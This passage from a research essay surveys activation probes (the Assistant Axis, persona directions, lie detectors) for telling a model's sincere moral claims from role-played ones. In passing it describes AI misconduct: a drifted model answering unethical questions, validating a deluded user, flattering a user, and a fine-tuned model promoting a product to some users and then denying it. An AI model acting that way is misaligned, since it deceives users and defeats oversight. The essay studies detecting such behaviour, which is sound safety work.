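In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the Valence-Assent Axis) derived such a measure for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and five system prompts for each.
2. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The questions invite different answers from different characters, for example about people who take credit for others' work.
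3. Another model judged how fully each reply played the role, and the researchers dropped the replies that didn't play it.
4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies, usually at the middle layer, to get a vector for the role.
5. They did the same for 1,200 replies in which the model had no system prompt or one such as "Respond as yourself".
6. They subtracted the average of the fully role-played vectors from the default average. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

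A reply's projection is its position along this axis. Suppose the model had only two activations, with a default average of (5, 2) and a role average of (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). A reply with activations (4, 0) has a projection of 0.6×4 + 0.8×0 = 2.4. The default average projects to 4.6 and the role average to −0.4, so the reply lies 56% of the way from the role average to the default average. A reply with activations (0, 3) also projects to 2.4, because differences at right angles to the axis don't affect the projection.

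An analysis of the role vectors alone gives better evidence for the axis than its existence does, since one can always subtract two averages. Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which the roles varied most had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. When they added the default Assistant, it lay only 3% of the range from one end, whereas on the next nine directions it was always at least 27% from both ends. The main difference between characters therefore seems to be how much they resemble the Assistant. The direction also has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer.

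Steering along the axis also changes how completely a model adopts a role. When Qwen was told to play an economist and a user asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, which suggests that the axis partly measures style. Traits such as "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end, and traits such as "dramatic" lie towards the other. A fictional soft-spoken vegan philosopher might therefore project closer to the Assistant than an equally fictional fiery vegan activist.

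### Drift without an instruction

A model can move along the axis even when nobody has asked it to play a role. Lu and colleagues had a second model act as the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and no system prompt for the model under study. The projections stayed in the Assistant's usual range during help with coding and writing, but fell well towards the role-playing end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held in all three models studied, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

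The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's projection, but only 10% of the variation in how far the projection moved from the previous reply. A model can therefore return to the Assistant range fairly quickly. In one conversation, Qwen's projection dropped when it played a broker of inside information, then recovered as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but after the recovery it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the samples.

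Coding may keep models in their default persona less reliably than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of 23 models from 10 organisations working as coding agents in long sessions, reports substantial drift in some of them. The drift mainly affected how the models talked about themselves and their style, and compacting the conversation to save space didn't reliably reverse it. The benchmark uses a judge to score the models' answers, so it doesn't establish that their activations moved along the Assistant Axis.

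Drift makes it harder to detect performances with the axis. Suppose a user spends an hour describing their grief and then asks whether it was wrong to put their father in a care home. Nobody has assigned the model a role, so its answer counts as an own-voice assertion, but its projection onto the axis may be as low as when it plays a character. The low projection could be a false alarm caused by the emotional tone. Or the model may have slipped into another persona, in which case the default stance measured earlier may be out of date.

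One test is to regenerate the answer while keeping the model near the Assistant. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which sets a minimum projection onto the axis and adds just enough of the axis to correct activations that fall below it. In a conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen had told an increasingly deluded user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. If capping left the verdict on the care home unchanged, the drift would probably have affected the model's manner more than its judgment.

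### Directions from honest and deceptive characters

The Assistant Axis contrasts one persona with all the others. The same arithmetic can contrast any two groups, and Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used it to look for deception. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a plausible denier, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and an archivist. Each character answered ten questions about situations in which it would be tempting to leave something out, such as handing over a project after ignoring warnings about it. The direction is

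d = (average of the deceptive characters' vectors) − (average of the honest characters' vectors)

A reply that scores higher along d looks more like the deceptive characters. Every character counts equally in its group's average. The researchers first subtracted the mean of all the characters from each vector, but that mean cancels out in the difference between the two group averages.

This method is attractive because it needs no examples of lies from the dataset it is tested on. A probe trained on one set of lies often learns features specific to that set, such as its topic or format. Mahadik and Skapars report that their directions transferred to five deception datasets and, with a second set of characters, to five sycophancy datasets. They also trained probes on just three numbers per reply, its positions along the three main directions of variation among the characters. For most pairs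 of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, although some did worse on their own training dataset.

The default Assistant lay close to the honest characters along this direction. That is a good sign for lie detection, but it means the direction cannot distinguish the default Assistant from a model playing an honest character, such as a whistleblower. A model playing a whistleblower is still performing, just as much as one playing a spin doctor.

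### Better transfer, except on Qwen

Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt this direction on larger models and tested it on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that the models generated themselves. They added ten characters to the original fifteen. Four of these, such as a "feigned novice", know an answer and deny it, and the other six are honest counterparts, some of whom truly don't know. They measured transfer by training a probe on one dataset, testing it on the others and averaging the AUROCs over all pairs. For the persona direction, they used the training set only to choose which end counts as lying.

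| Model | Widened persona direction | Probes trained on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 0.732 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.921 | 0.746 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.810 | 0.716 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.453 | 0.559 |

Poor role-play doesn't seem to explain Qwen's result, because transfer was still only 0.469 after Qwen played its characters more fully. A judge had first rated only 28% of its replies as fully in role, compared with 69% for Llama. Al Zami and colleagues raised Qwen's rate to 69% by moving the role description from the system prompt to the user's message and telling Qwen to stay in character. Most of the remaining shortfall in transfer came from a single dataset, and without it the persona direction did slightly better than the ordinary probes. They don't explain why Qwen's readings reverse on that dataset.

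It is also unclear how much of the success on Llama is related to deception. The direction clearly beat directions built from randomly chosen characters, but the improvement from adding the ten new characters was within the range that adding random ones produced. With the dataset that caused problems on Qwen left out, a direction that contrasts flatterers and yes-men with critics and sceptics transferred even better on Llama (0.936 against 0.917), although none of its characters is a deceiver. Ranking answers well also doesn't guarantee that a direction can detect lies reliably. With the threshold set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the widened direction caught 47% of Llama's lies.

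Some of the benchmark's lies may not be insincere in the relevant sense. One dataset consists of instructed deception, and a falsehood the model is instructed to produce is arguably a performance. The persona direction reached a near-perfect AUROC of 0.978 on that dataset with Llama, so a high benchmark score doesn't show that the direction distinguishes an instructed falsehood from a lie the model tells in its own voice.

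### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

The dataset on which Qwen failed contains hazardous questions. The model says whether it knows the answer to each, and researchers have checked separately whether it does. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 falsely deny knowing the answer, while most of its honest answers claim to know it, so a detector could do well just by recognising "I don't know".

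The direction built from only the ten new characters flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know. Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these replies, the widened direction's AUROC fell from 0.912 to 0.721, while the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions reached 0.733 or more. Random directions can do this well probably because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so their activations differ for reasons unrelated to lying.

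The results on the other models were similar but less uniform. On Qwen, every persona direction stayed within the random range. On Gemma, the widened direction was at the edge of the range, but there were only 34 lies to test. Mistral was the exception, where the original direction with fifteen characters scored 0.784, above the random limit of 0.755. Persona directions may therefore contain some information beyond wording, but this test detected little of it on most models.

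Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a direction that involves no characters. They asked each model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and prefilled the same denials after all of them. The direction is the difference between the two averages, so it reflects the questions rather than the wording of the replies. On the identically worded denials, it scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the random range. Its score was barely above that range on Qwen and within it on Gemma. The method has no direct moral counterpart because researchers cannot independently check whether a model disapproves of an act.

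The lesson about wording does apply to moral claims. In stories, villains say "There's nothing wrong with it" more often than assistants do, so a persona direction might flag that sentence whoever says it. The direction would then seem to detect performances until someone tested it on the default Assistant and it flagged a sincere statement that an act is harmless.

### From an active role to a mode of speaking

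None of these studies labelled claims as own-voice or performative. Using the Assistant Axis to tell them apart requires assuming that a low projection means the model is performing. Even if that is right, the performance may agree with the default stance, like the debater's speech for privacy. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. If both characters discuss torture, the angel will presumably condemn it, as the default Assistant would, and the demon will not. The axis could show that a role is active in both cases without showing which character disagrees with the default stance.

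Behavioural tests also suggest that a model can adopt an identity without adopting its values. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 biographical examples from which it inferred that it was Voldemort. It introduced itself by that name but refused to advise on how a leader could silence critical journalists. With a system prompt that told it to be Voldemort, it gave advice. They also tested Spiral, a persona that a short seed prompt brings out in GPT-4o. The model took on Spiral's identity and voice but refused all 40 harmful requests. Their measure of changed values mostly concerns harmful behaviour, so it could have missed smaller changes, such as a new opinion about eating meat.

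The axis could also miss an insincere assertion. If the model flatters the user who went through his girlfriend's phone by telling him this was fine, as he wants to hear, it is still speaking as the helpful Assistant, and nothing in his request moves it towards another character. Its projection onto the axis may be the same as for an honest answer. This is a conjecture, since Lu and colleagues didn't test such lies, but it follows from what the axis is built to measure.

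An example with invented numbers illustrates both problems. The average projection is 0 for fully played roles and 1 for the default Assistant, and the model writes "Eating meat is wrong" each time.

| Setting | Invented projection | Mode of speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.95 | Own-voice |
| Character in a novel | 0.30 | Performative |
| Assigned side in a debate | 0.75 | Performative |
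| "You are a committed vegan activist" | 0.55 | Performative |
| Direct question from a vegan the model wants to please | 0.94 | Own-voice |
| Direct question late in an emotional conversation | 0.60 | Own-voice |
| "You are a helpful assistant who believes that eating meat is wrong" | 0.93 | Performative |

A threshold of 0.85 classifies the first four settings correctly, but the emotional conversation falls below it although nobody has assigned a role. If the model's default stance is that eating meat is wrong, all four statements agree with it, so the low projections in the novel, the debate and the activist's reply don't indicate disagreement. If the default stance is that eating meat is not wrong, the answer to the vegan may be insincere, yet its projection of 0.94 is what one would expect from a sincere reply. At best, the projection could help identify the mode (the row of the two-by-two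 table), and identifying the stance (the column) would take a separate measurement of the model's judgment.

The figure for the novel is especially speculative. Lu and colleagues averaged over whole replies. They found that ordinary writing help stayed in the Assistant range, although requests for a particular authorial voice caused drift away from it. A chapter might have a fairly high average even if the character's own lines, averaged separately, would not.

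Stories may also differ internally from role-play. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break Gemma 3 4B's activations into features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from each of four role-play personas, but in almost none of the stories. The activist, who talks to a real user, may therefore be internally more like the Assistant than the character in the novel is, and a detector developed on either role-play or stories needs a separate test on the other.

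### A persona close to the Assistant

The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect with the axis. The instruction changes one of the Assistant's opinions but leaves its name, tone and job in place. The resulting claim is performative, like Sage's statements about divorce, but there is little reason to expect the projection to move. If direct answers naturally vary between 0.88 and 1, no threshold can separate a projection of 0.93 from them.

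Real personas already come close to this. Lu and colleagues picked out 50 roles near the Assistant end of the axis, such as lawyer and researcher, and found that the models typically accepted them while still describing themselves as AI. Danilov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a feature they associate with immersion in a character. The feature was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's replies and in at least 97.5% of those by a janitor, a factory robot and a dog. But it was active in only 45% of replies by Jane, an English teacher whose style was the closest to the Assistant's, so a detector based on it would miss more than half of them. The detector would also raise false alarms, because the feature was active in up to 23% of the Assistant's replies when users expressed stress.

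A detector could look for the particular moral outlook in the prompt instead of measuring distance from the Assistant, but such outlooks may be hard to tell apart. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3 8B statements by adherents of different ethical theories and political positions. The activations most characteristic of each group overlapped more among the ethical theories than among the political positions. The model only read these statements, however, and playing a utilitarian might leave a clearer trace than reading one. A prompt that adds a single belief to an otherwise ordinary Assistant would probably leave a fainter trace.

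## Building moral examples that isolate sincerity

When a model takes on a role, its prompt, vocabulary and likely answers all change too, so a probe meant to detect sincerity could be detecting any of these instead. Ruling this out requires examples in which they vary independently of whether the model is speaking sincerely or in a role. Work on lie detection shows what can go wrong without such examples.

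### Lie detectors under a shared prompt

To test whether lie detectors respond to the facts or to the role, von Klinski and colleagues used 15 personas that deny established facts. Five exist in the real world (a flat-earther, for example), five come from fiction and five from history. The prompts, such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", describe the persona without telling the model what to answer. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes/no questions in a short sentence, once in the role and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in the role.

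They then applied eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. On Llama, most reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer came with the assistant prompt and every false one with a persona prompt, so a probe could have scored this well just by detecting which kind of prompt was used.

The shared-persona prefill removes that shortcut by putting both answers under the same persona prompt. For example, playing a conspiracy theorist, the model answers in one reply that the 1969 Moon landing was real and in the other that the government filmed it on a set. A probe that follows the default stance should still rank the true answer higher. Cooney and colleagues built an earlier probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", and its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

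At 0.328, the probe scored the false answer higher in about two-thirds of pairs, so its signal had reversed rather than disappeared. It seems to track something that normally accompanies truth but that the persona prompt reverses. The answer that is more likely and follows the prompt is the true one under the assistant prompt, but the one about the film set under the conspiracy theorist's prompt.

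Prefilling alone doesn't explain the failure. When the experimenters put both answers under the assistant prompt, where the persona's answer was the one out of place, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991.

### Tests for three confounders

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected three confounders and built a test for each in which it conflicts with truth. In the likelihood test, the model takes a quiz that awards a point for every wrong answer, until a wrong answer is more likely than a right one. In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt leaves the model free to agree with her or not. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

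The table gives AUROCs on Llama for the new probe and four of the earlier ones.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
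| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, every earlier probe failed the compliance test except one that ranked truth and falsehood in the wrong order on the original responses. But compliance can't be the whole explanation. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt scored only 0.032 on that test and still reached 0.901 under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain.

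The experimenters trained the new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and added answers that conflict with instructions. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. They prefill "Yes" and "No" in turn and label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the prompt and the model assigns "No" a much higher probability. A probe that relied on likelihood or obedience would misclassify these examples.

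Perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising after this training. The score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is more informative, because the training data contained no personas. The conflicting answers raised that score from 0.885. Reading the token that ends the reply, instead of the last token of the statement, had earlier made a bigger difference, from 0.607 to 0.898. The probe was weakest on fictional characters, with an AUROC of only 0.693 for a British wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may mix facts about richly described fictional worlds with facts about the real one. A moral probe might have similar trouble with a fictional society that has its own moral code.

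The new probe measures only agreement with the default stance. Both answers come from the same conspiracy theorist, so its score doesn't measure the mode of speaking. A moral dataset has to vary agreement with the default stance and mode of speaking separately.

### A design with 1,600 texts

Suppose an experimenter samples a model repeatedly to measure its default stance on many moral claims, then selects 100 that it accepts, such as "Reading your partner's messages in secret is wrong", and 100 that it rejects, such as "Returning a lost wallet is wrong". Half the claims in each group should use the word "wrong" and half "fine", so that neither word predicts whether the model accepts the claim.

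The experimenter then asserts and denies every claim in four settings: an answer to a direct question, a character's line in a novel, an assigned side in a debate, and a reply under a persona instruction. The total is

200 claims × 2 (asserted or denied) × 4 settings = 1,600 texts

| | Agrees with the default stance | Contradicts the default stance |
|---|---|---|
| Own-voice (direct question) | 200 | 200 |
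| Performative (novel, debate, persona instruction) | 600 | 600 |

Experimenters can easily leave out the 600 performed claims that agree with the default stance, because role-play studies tend to use characters who disagree with the Assistant. If an experiment compared only the 200 own-voice claims that agree with the default stance and the 600 performed claims that contradict it, a probe that detected only agreement would appear to identify the mode of speaking perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. On all 1,600 texts, the same probe would score 0.5, because half of the own-voice claims and half of the performed claims agree with the default stance.

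The texts can be built as follows:

1. Write ten versions of each setting, for instance ten different requests for a line of fiction, and use each version for 20 claims.
2. Word every request so that the reply can consist of the claim alone. The fiction request might ask for only the character's line, without quotation marks.
3. Prefill the same sentence in all four settings, and read the activations at the full stop and at the token that ends the reply.
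4. Record how likely the model found each reply. Also have the model write its own replies in every setting, and label them separately.
5. After each performance, end the role and ask for the model's own view in the same conversation. Set the text aside if that view no longer matches the default stance.
6. Train one probe to predict the mode of speaking and another to predict agreement with the default stance.

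The ten versions of the debate prompt matter because a probe direction can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, placed identical tasks inside all of them, and computed a direction for each of the 36 combinations. Two directions from the same combination, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had a similarity of only 0.37. Adding tasks with one wording would therefore make the estimate more precise, but the direction would still depend heavily on that wording. By the same reasoning, an experimenter with a single debate prompt would do better to write nine more prompts than to add 1,800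 more claims.

The check after each performance helps catch claims wrongly labeled as performative. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt meant to make a model say something false may instead change what it believes. A long persona prompt full of arguments for veganism could change a model's moral judgment in this way. If the model still opposes eating meat after the role ends, the experimenter cannot assume that its earlier claim was only a performance. Short prompts that describe a role without arguing for its views should cause fewer such cases.

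The 200 own-voice claims that contradict the default stance help to separate stance from mode, but they aren't lies, because the model didn't choose the words. Most are also unlikely replies, whereas a villain's approval of cruelty may be quite likely, so a mode probe could rely on likelihood instead of mode. One way to address this is to compare own-voice and performative texts that are about equally probable under the model.

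In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe a large training set for lie detectors that includes lies told by models in games and under pressure. For those parts, they also added text that the models had not generated under the same conditions, so that a probe could not rely on whether a model wrote it. In the moral dataset, every setting should likewise contain both prefilled claims and claims the model generates itself.

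For the stance probe, the experimenter can adapt von Klinski and colleagues' conflicting answers and take the labels from the default stance. Nobody has yet shown that this works as well for moral claims as it does for chemical symbols.

### Splitting the data

All eight texts about a claim must go into the same part of the data, or the probe could recognise in the test what it learned about that claim in training. The experimenter might use 120 claims for training, 40 for choosing the layer and 40 for the final test. One kind of performance should also be missing from the training data entirely. If that is the debate, the mode probe trains on

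120 claims × 2 × 3 settings = 720 texts

The final test consists of 80 direct answers and 80 debate claims, all about acts that were not in the probe's training data. The experimenter repeats the procedure with the novel held out, and again with the persona instruction held out.

Two of the ten versions of the direct question should appear only with the 40 test claims. Otherwise, a probe could learn to recognize the training questions and classify everything else as a performance, and it would pass even when tested on a held-out performance.

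In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained probes to tell whether a moral question appealed to a rule or to an act's consequences, holding out one source of questions at a time for testing. Accuracy was at least 90% on three of the four sources, but 52% on the other, about the same as guessing. In that source, both kinds of question began with nearly the same words.

The design also provides less independent evidence than one might expect from 1,600 texts, because they cover only 200 claims and three kinds of performance. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole claims, and success on held-out debate texts is evidence about only one new kind of performance. Accuracy is also misleading because three-quarters of the texts are performative, so a classifier that labels every text as performative is right 75% of the time.

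### The context is what makes a claim performative

Von Klinski and colleagues could keep the prompt fixed because a true answer and a false one can follow the same prompt. This isn't possible when comparing sincere and performative assertions. In the debate, "Eating meat is wrong" is performative because earlier text assigned the model that side. If the experimenter deletes that text, the claim is no longer performative. If the entire context and the reply stay the same, the model computes the same activations, so no probe can tell the two cases apart.

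A probe for the mode of speaking, sincere or performative, can always use some difference in context. It might respond to the word "debate", to a system prompt or to any instruction about what to say. These cues are part of what makes a claim performative, so it is hard to say when relying on them is a mistake. A useful working standard is that the probe should detect the mode across many different cues and ignore those cues when they don't change the mode.

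Research on whether models recognise tests has faced a similar problem, because test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, that ordinary requests lack. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary requests to Llama 3.1 8B in test formats, and a standard probe misclassified 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format misclassified only 7.2%, but this doesn't show that it would work on a format absent from its training data.

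An experimenter can separate appearance from mode in the same way, at least partly. If a user pastes in a chapter of a novel and sincerely asks whether the husband in it did anything wrong, the context looks like fiction but the answer is an own-voice assertion. An ordinary question that ends with "Answer as a butcher would" still looks like a direct question, but it calls for a performance. The texts should also match in length, and the experimenter needs to check the rewritten ones for artefacts. Some prompts in Devbunova's first rewrites accidentally contained answers, which partly hid the probe's dependence on format. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe misclassified about 95% of the multiple-choice rewrites, up from between 55% and 70%.

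The examples also need a control for irrelevant context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed different sentences before a statement and measured how far a truth probe's score moved. For probes trained without any preceding sentences, unrelated or scrambled text often moved the score about as much as a relevant premise. Training with relevant premises reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The models were small and are now old, but the check is easy to run. If adding a paragraph about train timetables before a direct question moves a mode probe's score as far as a persona instruction does, the probe is not measuring performance.

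### Keeping most of the context the same

Some designs reduce the difference in context to a few words. In one, the model plays a jealous husband for several turns, and the user then asks whether reading a partner's messages is wrong. Just before the question, the user writes either "We paused the scene and have now resumed it" or "We resumed the scene and have now paused it". The earlier role-play is identical in both versions, and the two sentences use the same words in a different order. The model should answer as the husband after the first sentence and as the default Assistant after the second. The experimenter can switch between the two several times to see whether the probe's score changes with each switch.

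A character's claim and the model's own can also appear in one reply. The user asks for a butcher's line and the model's own view, in either order, and the experimenter prefills the same reply each time: "1. Eating meat is fine. 2. Eating meat is fine." The second sentence is the model's own assertion if the user asked for the butcher's line first, and a performance if the user asked for it second. Its wording and position in the reply are the same in both cases, so if the probe's score for it changes with the requested order, vocabulary alone can't explain the difference. The probe might still have learned to detect that the model is following a request about a butcher, so the test should include characters absent from training.

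Ambiguous prompts test whether the probe follows the model's interpretation when the wording leaves it open. Suppose a user who has been writing the story with the model asks, "So is it fine to read her messages?" The question could be for the husband or for the Assistant. After the model answers, the experimenter asks it whose view that was and samples 20 replies. If the model calls the answer its own view in 16 replies for one prompt and 5 for another, the probe should place the first answer closer to an own-voice assertion. The model may be wrong about whose view it gave, so these replies shouldn't be the only label.

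Sincerity can vary while the whole text stays fixed only if the model itself changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for lies, using versions of a model fine-tuned to have different hidden goals. When two versions deny having a particular goal, the denial is false for the version that has it and true for the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, but a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was a small neural network that uses activations from several layers and many tokens, so a linear probe might do worse.

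To vary the mode of speaking without changing the text, an experimenter could fine-tune two copies of a model to respond to the labels "blue" and "green" in the system prompt. In one copy, "blue" means "answer as a character" and "green" means "answer as usual". In the other, the meanings are reversed. The same transcript, with the label "blue" and the reply "Eating meat is wrong", is then a performance from one copy and an own-voice assertion from the other. Neither the label nor the identity of the copy predicts the mode by itself, so a linear probe could not succeed using only separate representations of the two.

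Another of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models suggests that such training is feasible. When the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer, the model promoted a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. A probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same kind of denial to free users. A short label can therefore change both a model's behaviour and a probe's reading. But a response to a trained label may not resemble ordinary role-play, so a probe developed on the two copies would still have to work on the 1,600 texts.

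### What a reader of the transcript already knows

Every study of this kind needs a text-only baseline, which predicts the mode from the words without the activations of the model under study. It should use the same splits as the probe. The simplest version uses only the claim. It should score 0.5, because each sentence appears in all four settings. A higher score would mean the texts contain a leak. A stronger version uses word counts from the full transcript or a text encoder, as the preference study did. The strongest uses a capable language model to classify, from the transcript, whether the claim is an own-voice assertion.

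Shi's study shows why one baseline isn't enough. On questions built from the training templates, a word-counting classifier and the activation probe were both 100% accurate. On 32 newly written questions, the word counter fell to 50% and the probe to 59%. That difference could be due to chance, since 59% is 19 correct answers out of 32, and guessing would do at least that well nearly one time in five. A simple list of keywords that Shi chose by hand was 75% accurate.

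Asking the model is another easy baseline. After a claim, the experimenter can ask "Was that your own view?" and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar measure for lies. Across eight models with hidden goals, the measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their probe. The experimenter should also score directions unrelated to the mode. Noël found that a direction containing no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of published scores.

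In the 1,600-text design, a good reader will probably identify the mode almost every time, because the experimenter used the prompt to assign the labels. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a limit that applies here. If the transcript settles a fact, the activations contain no more information about that fact than the transcript does. For the mode of speaking M, the activations h and the transcript T,

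I(M; h) ≤ I(M; T) = H(M)

H(M) is the uncertainty about the mode before anyone sees the text, and I is how much seeing h or T reduces it. If a quarter of the texts are in the model's own voice, H(M) is about 0.81 bits. A perfect reader gets all of this information from the transcript, and the activations cannot provide more. A limited reader may still find the information easier to extract from the activations.

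If a reader of the transcript can identify the mode as accurately as the probe, the probe hasn't revealed anything hidden about it. The probe may still be useful when the observer can't see the whole transcript, for example when a developer keeps the system prompt secret. Its success also shows that a simple classifier can detect the difference in the model's internal representations, and steering can then test whether those representations affect behaviour. The probe may also be preferable because it takes much less compute to run than a second large model.

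Activations can add information beyond the text when the correct label depends on the model as well as the text. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The transcript alone doesn't show this, so the correct label came from rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. The same method could show whether a persona instruction caused a moral verdict. The experimenter would rerun the vegan activist's conversation without the instruction and record whether the verdict changed. A probe that predicted the result from the original run would give an observer information that the prompt and reply don't. The test should include claims for which a reader can't guess the model's default stance from common opinion.

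### Confounders, controls and warning signs

| Possible confounder | Control | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Ten versions of each setting, with some used only in the test | The AUROC is high on familiar versions and near 0.5 on new ones |
| One kind of performance | Hold out the novel, the debate and the persona instruction in turn | The probe misses the performance that was absent from training |
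| Agreement with the default stance | Claims that agree and claims that contradict it, in both modes | Among performed claims alone, the mode score separates those that agree from those that contradict |
| Topic or moral vocabulary | Use every claim in all four settings and split the data by claim | A baseline that sees only the claim scores above 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the reply | Compare texts that the model found about equally likely | The probe's advantage disappears in the matched comparison |
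| Obedience to instructions | Add a formatting rule in both modes, with some replies that follow it and some that break it | Breaking the rule moves the score as much as a change of mode |
| Who wrote the text | Include on-policy and prefilled claims in every setting | The score separates the two sources within a single mode |
| Appearance or length of the context | Sincere questions about fiction, performances that look like plain questions, and unrelated text of matched length | Sincere answers about a novel score as performances, or unrelated text moves the score as much as a role |
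| Words that announce a role | Prompts with the same words in a different order | The score stays the same when the order changes the mode |
| A change in judgment caused by the prompt | Ask for the model's own view after the role ends | The view no longer matches the default stance |
| Any large difference between the groups | Directions unrelated to the mode of speaking | The unrelated directions score about as well as the probe |

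## Testing on arguments for an assigned side

A model can argue for a side it doesn't hold without playing a character. If a student preparing for a debate asks for the strongest case for the death penalty, the model can write it while remaining the default Assistant. A detector based on the Assistant Axis measures how far a reply is from the default Assistant, so it could easily treat the argument as ordinary writing help. A detector that works on role-played villains and historical figures therefore needs a separate test on assigned arguments.

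The text of the speech may not reveal the assignment either. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 contested questions, including 50 moral dilemmas. The system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", and the user prompt asked for the strongest first-person argument for one side, written as if the writer genuinely held the view. Two other models then classified each reply, given the question but not the request. Both classified 99% of the replies as stating a view as the model's own.

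### Two copies arguing about consciousness

Lampinen and colleagues tested what happens to a factuality probe when a model argues both sides. They used a conversation scripted by another model, in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one saying yes and the other no. At successive points, they appended questions on the topic and scored both possible answers on the factuality dimension they had trained with opposite-day examples.

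After a few turns, the scores began to swing with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the swings to role-play. A change of belief is an unlikely explanation, since the belief would have to reverse every time the other copy spoke. The full sequence of readings could therefore help identify a performance, because the scores of a model that had been persuaded should not swing back at the next turn. But a single reading in the middle of a speech would tend to match the side being argued, which would make both speeches look sincere.

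This was one conversation, and the probed model didn't write it. The readings come from answers to added questions, not from the sentences of the argument, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question may itself change the role. The topic was what the model is, not a moral question, and the experimenters could label one answer as factual.

The original judgment may still be present in the activations when a probe's reading reverses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth was still linearly recoverable in contexts where a factual probe trained only on truthful contexts had inverted. Like the probe that flipped on opposite day, such probes may track the answer the task calls for instead of the true one. When the task calls for a false answer to a yes/no question, a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for truth has an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer. Opposite-day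 training addresses one version of this problem, but it may not cover debates. A moral probe should also train on speeches for both sides, with each speech labeled with the default stance.

### Reading the model's own side before it argues

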